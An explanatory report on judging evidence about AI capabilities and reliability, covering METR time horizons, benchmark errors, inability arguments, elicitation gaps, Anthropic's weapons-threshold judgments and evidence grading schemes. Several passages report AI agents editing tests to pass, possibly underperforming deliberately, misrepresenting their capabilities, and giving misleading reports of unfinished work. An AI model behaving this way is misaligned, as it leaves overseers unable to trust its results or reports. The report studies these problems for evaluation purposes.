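The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an invented β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 95% horizon would be about five minutes and the 99% horizon about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't show that a model can do 12-hour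 tasks reliably.

The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, which added much longer tasks because the old set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

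A record that quotes such a figure should also quote its interval, which can be very wide. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the chart with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had solved nearly everything in the old task set, which contained few very long tasks, and that many of the human times for those were guesses. METR calculates the interval by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time, which accounts for the clustering of repeated runs.

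The interval doesn't cover every source of error. METR found that using only its private tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The choice of curve also matters. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks, so removing them lowered the 50% horizon even though the model's results were strictly better.

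The human times add a further error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that uncertainty about these times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Claims about how fast AI is improving are therefore more reliable than claims about what one model can do, which are the claims a competency record needs.

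Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but they cite METR's finding that it predicts success poorly for understanding video, so a supplier of invoice software can't assume the scale applies to its tasks.

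METR also warns against reading a horizon as the time an agent can work alone. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. Two hours is how long the task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

### Scores on real work

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. A benchmark called "software engineering" might contain only tidy, self-contained problems with automatic checks. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and for the November update it tried some that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly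 below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. The article also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of the models' horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated those estimates from an index that combines many benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap. The results of a small trial at the research organisation Epoch AI point in the same direction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of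 capabilities.

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by using freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

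A rise from about 2.5% of projects to 41% within 13 months is strong evidence of greater capability. Fable 5.2 can complete a substantial share of these projects to a professional standard. This doesn't mean it can do 41% of all freelance work, because the projects may not be representative of the market. A particular client also can't assume a 41% chance of success. The model might nearly always succeed at one kind of project and never at another, so the client needs the results for similar projects.

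About 59% of the deliveries still fall short. Whether the model is good enough depends on how easily the client can spot a bad delivery. A client who orders a logo can reject a bad one at a glance, but a client who orders a structural drawing may have to pay an engineer to check it.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show why a record has to name the test. The model has a time horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks, but it completes about a fifth of the freelance projects acceptably. These results are compatible because the tasks and the grading differ.

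### Faulty tasks, leaked tasks and lenient graders

A well-chosen benchmark can still contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. If every faulty task marked correct work as wrong, a perfect agent would score 52%. Accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their results much better. Some agents had looked overconfident because the answer key marked their correct work as wrong.

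However, removing bad tasks leaves less evidence of reliability. If an agent passes all 26 remaining tasks, the result supports only the claim that it fails at most 11% of the time. Repeating each task five times, as the researchers did, adds little evidence if the runs are strongly correlated. A small benchmark of sound tasks can reveal large differences between models, but it can't show that a model is 99% reliable.

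Leaked tasks inflate scores. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may remember a solution that it couldn't have worked out. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers can't see. Comparing a model's scores on public and private tasks can suggest a leak but can't prove one. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage on METR's public tasks came from a handful of problems about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and the model does well on that type of problem elsewhere, so METR's analyst suspected that a few tasks were simply having a large effect.

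An agent can also pass a task without doing it, for example by editing the test that checks its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of reward hacking in its runs, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores.

Ordinary grading errors matter too, and a tester can correct for them. Suppose an automatic grader accepts every good bug fix but also accepts 30% of the bad ones. If it passes 90% of the agent's fixes, the true success rate is (0.9 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 86%. A clean record is also weaker evidence with this grader, because it detects only 70% of failures. After 300 trials with no reported failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.4%, rather than the 1% it would be with a perfect grader. The tester can measure how often the grader accepts bad fixes by giving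 it fixes known to be bad.

### Whether a model can forecast its own success

If an agent could predict which tasks it would probably fail, it could hand them to a person. This requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination means that the agent assigns higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which tasks to check.

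Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each run. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it had worsened in some of the newest models. Self-ratings may therefore be more useful for structured customer service than for open-ended research.

The researchers' summary measure of predictability can hide this difference. It is one minus the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The agent that always reports 90% gets a high score of 0.91, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence gets 0.99, though its confidence is equally uninformative. A record should therefore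 report discrimination separately.

A rating made after the run can help a reviewer decide whether to accept a finished bug fix, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment. Deciding whether to assign a task requires a forecast beforehand, which need not come from the agent. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained a separate predictor on ratings of each question's demands.

An agent's statement that it is 95% sure becomes evidence of reliability only once somebody has compared many such statements with results. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 independent tasks and fails 100. It reported high confidence on 700 of the tasks and failed 7 of those. If the tester defined "high confidence" beforehand, they can record that the agent fails at most about 1.9% of the tasks on which it reports high confidence. The other 300 tasks, which include 93 failures, go to a person. The claim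 is based on the 1,000 graded results and covers only the kinds of task among them.

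## Evidence that a model cannot do something

The invoice entry lists handwriting as untested. Suppose the supplier gives the reader 200 handwritten invoices and it gets none completely right. That result doesn't support changing the entry to "cannot read handwriting", because the scans may have been too coarse, or a different instruction text might have helped. The claim would be false if a customer enlarged the images first and the reader then got even one invoice right.

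One genuine success proves that a model has an ability, however often it failed before. But a leaked answer, a lenient grader or a lucky guess can look like a genuine success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it. Failures are weaker evidence, because they show only that particular testers, with the effort they made, didn't find the ability.

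More failures strengthen the evidence only up to a point. The method that gives a lower bound on reliability can also give an upper bound, so 200 failures in a row put the success rate for that setup at no more than about 1.5%. But at 1.5%, someone who can make 50 independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate that low is useless for bookkeeping, but an attacker trying to break into a network may need only one success.

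The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the supplier wrongly rules out handwriting, some buyers miss a useful feature, but a developer that wrongly concludes that a model can't help people make weapons may release it without the safeguards it needs. The invoice reader's supplier need only describe the attempt: "Handwriting: 0 of 200 correct with version 2.3, one instruction text, scans as received; no other setup tried." A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to argue for a broader claim than that its own attempt failed.

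### The premises of an inability argument

Such arguments usually form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the "inability argument" that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even if anyone could use it without restrictions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that early safety cases will probably rely on this argument, but that it stops working once models cross the danger thresholds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. It starts with the ways an attack could happen, derives test tasks from them, specifies how to run the tests and connects the results to the conclusion.

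A model's failure on tests shows that it lacks an ability only if four premises are true: the tasks represent the ability, the testers elicited it well, the model tried, and users won't be much better at eliciting it than the testers were. If each premise were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 66%. If any of them is false, the model may still lack the ability, but the tests no longer show that it does.

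A test task represents a dangerous ability if nobody could cause the harm with a model that fails the task. Testers may overlook a way to cause the harm with such a model, so *Safety Cases* also requires them to be about as good as users at finding these ways. For example, in tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two stronger GPT-5.6 models found vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves, and OpenAI placed them below its highest cyber risk level. This result is good evidence about autonomous attacks but much weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could do by using those pieces and supplying the missing steps.

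Scoring rules can also make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one automated test, just under the company's 0.80 threshold for a notable result, while an earlier model had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earn points, rather than to a loss of ability.

Treating a failed test as evidence that a model cannot do something assumes that the model tried. The simplest exception is a refusal, which scores zero whatever the model knows. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on a version without the usual harmlessness safeguards. That version still sometimes considered refusing, but Anthropic judged that this happened on too few tasks to affect the conclusions much. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case its failures would be poor evidence of a limit.

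Whether users will get more out of a model than its testers did depends on who the users are and how long they have. A test team works for a few weeks, while users have the model for months and share what they learn. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they justify their elicitation as comparable to what likely attackers could do. One provider scored 75%. Its framework listed techniques such as further training and teams of cooperating agents, and tied the effort to attackers' resources, but it didn't specify those resources or how much computing power the further training used.

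*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that testers have no natural place to stop, because further improvement is always possible. They could put in more effort than any likely attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and leaves the right amount as an open question. It also notes that a technique discovered after a model's release could show that the model had too few safeguards.

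### How much better elicitation adds

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it would do with better elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR showed in 2024 that elicitation mattered much more than model version on some agentic tasks. On such tasks, a test with poor elicitation could therefore understate a model's ability by more than a new version would improve it.

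McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of the token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write during a test. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger budgets than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, a summary replaced the earlier part.

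| Benchmark | Usual budget → new budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
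| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The FrontierMath set also had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. But the table still shows that little improvement from changing one test condition doesn't establish a limit. More tokens did almost nothing for HealthBench, and a tester who varied only the token budget might conclude that the models had reached their limit. But letting them resubmit raised the share of answers above a set mark by 14 points.

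On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but 9.3 when they didn't. The relevant figure depends on the use. Someone attacking a computer finds out at once whether the attack worked, while a patient usually can't tell whether medical advice is correct. Both figures come from lenient scoring, which counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. Scoring only the first or last submission gave lower results on most of the benchmarks, and a buyer who receives one answer should look for that kind of score.

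The most important results on model limits come from cybersecurity. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so the tests give only a lower bound on each model's ability. On a simulated 32-step attack, the oldest and newest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off before the cap of 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of what it could do, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A curve that flattens at a low score, as Sonnet 4.5's did, is about the best evidence of inability that this kind of test can provide, but it applies only to this way of using the tokens.

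Extra budget doesn't help everywhere, even within security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored finished runs as if each had stopped after spending $0.80. On Cybench, a set of attack challenges, larger budgets brought more successes, though unevenly. On a benchmark of defensive work, more money and more tool calls brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score at a lower cost than some rivals.

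Newer models generally made better use of large budgets in the UK study, so a budget that was adequate for testing last year's model may understate what this year's can do. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, and they describe the gains as a minimum. They didn't train the models further on the tasks, which *Safety Cases* would require before anyone concludes that a model is incapable.

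Some failures come from the test setup rather than the model. While preparing the Mythos 5 tests, Anthropic found that faulty tool calls had slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.8's earlier scores. In another test, Anthropic gave models more time and tokens, along with graded reports of eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 then did better on all but one measure.

### Which effort setting to test

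When a model has several effort levels, testers have to choose one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the company ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because most people use the models that way. The company ran capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities".

A safety test estimates how the model behaves with ordinary users. Few of them use it at maximum effort, so results at that setting would be unrepresentative. A test for dangerous capabilities estimates the most that a determined user could get out of the model. Such a user will turn the effort up, so low-effort results would make the model look safer than it is. The safety tests still have a gap, because the August release came with a slider for effort, and good behaviour at the lowest setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour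 at the highest.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. That description is more accurate, because even the best score among the settings tested doesn't limit what other people could achieve. Maximum effort may not even produce that score, as Claude Fable 5's results on Vending-Bench showed. The July card for GPT-5.6 avoids part of the problem by plotting results across effort levels, so a buyer can find the score for the setting they will use and a risk assessor can look for the highest score.

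### Why Mythos 5 was a close call

In June 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns giving people with basic technical training help with known weapons, and Anthropic treats the model as having crossed it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of scarce, world-leading experts.

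Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Besides reviews by its own and outside specialists, it had results from several trials and automated tests, including these:

| Exercise | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial in biology | Five teams of three | Moderate to high help on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
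| Planning trial in chemistry | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate help, and more than the internet group had |
| Design exercise with a beneficial goal | Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, for 16 hours | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Automated test of prediction and design | Eight runs, compared with 57 skilled people | Better on average than three-quarters of the people |

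The design exercise produced the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic took it to suggest that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But with only six teams, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. All six teams also had the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The result is therefore not proof, but these limitations offer little reassurance, because a trial this small could just as easily miss a real effect.

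Reviewers also called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic weighed two weaknesses against this. The model was good at recombining published ideas but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, sometimes carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them, and was too optimistic about its designs. Anthropic didn't base its conclusion on some other faults, such as invented citations, because it expected better prompts and a better harness to fix them. Anthropic also couldn't check whether any of the biological designs would work in reality.

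Two further considerations led to the judgement of "not crossed". AI systems tend to do less well in real work than on neat tests, and getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and often several attempts. The need for expertise is a weak argument here, because CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which can hire someone who is good at using language models.

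The outcome also depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, but a model meets CB-2 only if it can replace experts. If the threshold were acceleration, the same evidence might have led to the opposite conclusion. Despite its judgment, Anthropic added the biology classifiers to the public version, Fable 5.

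### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about two later versions, Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of the design exercise for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report from any model had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still misjudged which ideas were new and which details were important.

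Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross CB-2. He objects to the method because each model does somewhat better than the last, Anthropic decides that the improvement isn't enough, and nobody outside the company knows what result would have been enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses and that their capabilities will then jump. He isn't convinced that these tests would detect the jump in advance.

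Anthropic does set some score thresholds in advance. In June, for example, it had already decided that beating three-quarters of the human participants on the automated test would be notable, and Mythos 5 did so. But Anthropic treats success on that test as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability, so exceeding the threshold doesn't show that a model has it. A stated limit for the exercise Anthropic relies on most would help, such as "we will treat the model as CB-2 if any report scores 6 out of 10 for feasibility" (an invented figure). That would address the complaint about the missing number but only part of the worry about a step change, because a new technique could appear a month after the test.

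In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article on the company's August assessment, Mowshowitz criticizes the threshold's wording, which had narrowed to the replacement of scarce human expertise and left out other ways a model could help. Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's verdict on a separate threshold, for AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic had based that verdict for Mythos 5 partly on the absence of a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Days before the 5.2 release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If both figures measure the same thing, an estimate that extends to 3 can't support a claim that the true value is below 2.

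### Limits inherited from a stronger model

Testing every model this thoroughly would be expensive, and a developer can sometimes avoid it. If a strong model can't do something, and a new model is no better at anything the task requires, the new model can't do it either. Anthropic calls this an inherited bound. It relied on one for the research-speed threshold when assessing Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, its two releases before Mythos 5, because Mythos Preview was more capable than either. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model yet, so the company had to assess it directly.

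Claude Sonnet 5, released three weeks later, was again a candidate for an inherited bound, because Anthropic found that it didn't extend the limits set by Anthropic's larger models. Claude Opus 5 is a slightly less straightforward candidate. Anthropic describes it as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at the specific skills behind the limit, so a sound comparison has to cover those skills.

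Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 comes closer to this. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many tests, so Anthropic couldn't make a general claim of weakness. It argued instead that the two models differed only modestly in chemistry and biology, and that Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

An inherited bound also carries over any mistake in the original. If testers failed to bring out an ability in the stronger model, the evidence for every weaker model that relies on that result has the same gap. A developer who later finds a better way to bring out abilities should therefore retest the strongest model first, then review all the records that depend on it.

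### A limit that applies to mid-2025 models

The largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a biology laboratory shows that a well-run study can quickly become outdated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used a model.

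Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models were no help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

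They therefore combined the results of all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A competency record should quote the upper bound of 2.62, because a reader could take "no significant difference" to mean that the effect was zero. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

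The bound applies to people and models together. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. On the one task where the researchers could check, participants who used the models more did no better. More skilled users might have got more help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

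The models date from summer 2025, mostly from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived partway through the trial. In the UK study of token budgets, later generations could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks where the researchers compared them. None of those benchmarks involves a laboratory, so they can't show how far the 2.62 figure has moved, but the improvement makes it unsafe to apply that figure to a model released in late 2026. The entry in a record should name the models, the users and their training, and give the dates of the trial (June to August 2025) instead of the date the results came out (February 2026).

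## Who produced the evidence and how far it can be trusted

The invoice reader's 97% score is stronger evidence if a customer drew the 1,200 invoices at random than if the supplier picked them. A record can show such differences by grading its evidence separately from its results, so that readers don't mistake a high score from a weak source for a well-tested one.

### Asserted, self-tested and independently tested

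The Agent Reliability Profile, the draft format for financial institutions, grades evidence on three levels:

| Level | What happens | What the record may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The bank compiles its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent. | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions we tested |
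| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in the bank's environment and signs a report | The same, tested by someone other than us |

Level 2 testing catches mistakes that don't show in the paperwork. If a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential allows writing, a Level 1 Profile records the conflict, while a Level 2 test involves trying to write something. Level 3 adds protection against a bank assessing itself too leniently. It doesn't make the tests any better, because the outside assessor uses the same testing tool under the same requirements, and any weaknesses in the scenarios remain.

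Two banks with Level 3 Profiles can't compare their results because each agent was tested with its own bank's data, tools and rules. Hsu and colleagues add a separate flag for results that are comparable across institutions. The flag requires an independent assessor to run the agent in a shared test environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. It is independent of the three levels, so an agent at Level 1 could have it. It isn't a fourth level because a good result in the shared environment, which differs from the bank's own, adds no assurance about the agent's behaviour in production.

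The Profile also labels the source of each important field as measured, derived from the running configuration, taken from a document, attested by the owner, or absent. In the invoice entry, the 97% would be "measured" and the version number could come from the configuration. The statement that a bookkeeper approves every payment would be "attested" until somebody checked the payment log. The name of whoever chose the invoices would be "absent". The labels don't show who took the measurements, so a reader also needs the assurance level.

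### Whether the lowest level should decide

A bank may have stronger evidence for some parts of its claim than for others. The Profile therefore gives one level for each of its four scope axes (autonomy tier, domain, actions and controls) and uses the lowest as the headline:

L = (L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C), headline = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside firm has tested the agent's autonomy tier and actions, the bank has tested whether the agent stays within its domain, and the only evidence for the controls is the bank's own documentation. The vector is then (3, 2, 3, 1) and the headline is Level 1, which is also the headline for an agent that nobody has ever run.

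The claim is rated at the lowest level of its four parts because it fails if any part is false. Independent tests of the agent's actions offer little assurance if the transaction limit and the emergency stop exist only on paper. The average of the four levels, 2.25, would hide this weakness. The ML Test Score, a checklist for machine-learning systems, likewise uses the lowest of its four section scores so that a team can't neglect any section.

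The rule discards information by treating (3, 3, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) alike, so a bank that can't improve its weakest axis gets no credit in the headline for independent tests of the others. The problem is greatest on platforms where staff build their own agents. About 20,000 employees do this at the bank BNY, and testing every agent independently would be very expensive. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an assessor verify the platform's controls once, at Level 3, while the Profiles of most agents built on it stay at Level 1. A customer who accepts only headline Level 2 or above would reject all of those agents, even though an outsider had tested the controls that limit them.

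The minimum guards well against overstatement but is a poor filter. A buyer can instead compare the full vector with a required level for each axis, such as Level 3 for actions and controls and Level 2 for the rest. An agent at (2, 2, 3, 3) would pass, but the one at (3, 2, 3, 1) would fail on controls, so the bank would know to test those next.

A low level means that less is known about an agent, not that the agent is unreliable. Even a 3 for autonomy depends partly on the bank, because only its approval logs show whether reviewers really examine the agent's proposals.

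### Agent cards: claims without evidence

Some software chooses between agents on much less evidence. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google released in April 2025, lets one company's agent delegate work to another's. Each agent has an "agent card", a small data file that its provider can publish at a standard web address. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* calls the card a "self-description" that other agents read to decide whether an agent suits a task.

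The most important part of an A2A agent card is its list of skills, each with a name, a description, tags and sample requests. A routing agent reads this list to decide where to send work, so Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises developers to treat the samples more like product copy than documentation. The protocol doesn't define what any skill means. Ghumare notes that matching a task to an agent still takes a language model or the customer's own routing table. If a card lists "invoice processing", the model has to guess whether that includes credit notes. The card's separate "capabilities" field covers technical features such as streaming.

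None of the card's 14 standard fields is for test results. A provider can sign the card so that readers can check whether anyone has altered it since. But Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about what the agent does. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public cards. Open publication is therefore still rare, though the count misses cards that companies use only internally.

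A signature is stronger evidence when the signer has tested the agent. *AgentDID* (2026) describes a credential in which an outside issuer signs the agent's benchmark scores and adds a link to the report and a fingerprint of the test data. Its sample credential has an overall rating of 0.785, the average of four scores between 0.68 and 0.89. The lowest score is for work with an operating system, so a buyer who needs that skill should use that score rather than the overall rating. The Profile's minimum rule is meant to expose this kind of weakness, which the average hides.

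### Evidence that someone else can rerun

Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, propose a registry that connects each claim to its evidence. A publisher submits a structured description of one version of an agent, and the registry stores it under a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash. A separate evidence record then contains:

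- the agent version and the hash of its description
- the method, including the version of the test harness
- the inputs, such as settings and the seeds that control randomness
- the output files, each with its own hash
- optionally, a signed statement from someone who vouches for the result

For the invoice reader, this record would include the 1,200 invoices, the instruction text and the reader's answers. A buyer could rerun the test or check a sample of the answers by hand. If the supplier released version 2.4 with a new description, the old evidence would still refer to version 2.3, and the buyer could see that nobody had tested 2.4.

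A hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the invoices were typical or the bookkeepers' entries correct. Because the signed statement is optional, every item in the record may come from the supplier. Nobody can rerun a test if a provider withdraws the underlying model or changes it without changing its name.

Pautsch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether such records help people choose better agents. Their first experiment tested search, using eight agents with overlapping skills and 24 requests, each with one best match. A text search of the agents' cards put the right agent first for 20 of the 24 requests (83%). When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, the right agent came first only 74% of the time on average, although it was in the top three slightly more often. The interviews increased the time per request from about half a second to 101 seconds. The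 researchers also report that agents misrepresented their capabilities in this experiment. Eight agents are too few for firm conclusions, but the result gives no reason to accept an agent's answers about itself in place of a test.

Agents' reports on finished work are unreliable too. In the scenarios tested in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A record that labels a result "measured" should therefore rest on logs or finished files, not on the agent's summary.

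### AgentStripes: the same release, different evidence

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, tried out a grading scheme on real agents and measured how often it gave the same answer twice. The scheme assesses how well developers have built one released version of an agent, rather than how well it performs tasks. It covers 40 properties, such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether actions with real effects wait for approval. Each property gets a rating r from 0 to 3 and, separately, an evidence level:

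| Evidence level | Source | Usual credit e | Most stripes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | 4 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 |
| E5a | The assessor's own test environment | 1.00 | 6 |
| E5b | Tests independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

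A property earns (r/3) × e. The weighted total, out of 100, gives one "stripe" per 12.5 points, up to seven. Separate rules then cap the number of stripes. The last column shows the most stripes a release can get when its weakest evidence for any key safety behaviour is at that level, so strong evidence elsewhere can't compensate. Another rule limits a release to one stripe if any of its basic safeguards is rated below 2.

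Because the score multiplies quality by evidence, a strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation (1 × 0.50 = 0.50) scores higher than an adequate one that is visible in the code (0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47). Naik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report the two ratings separately beside the total.

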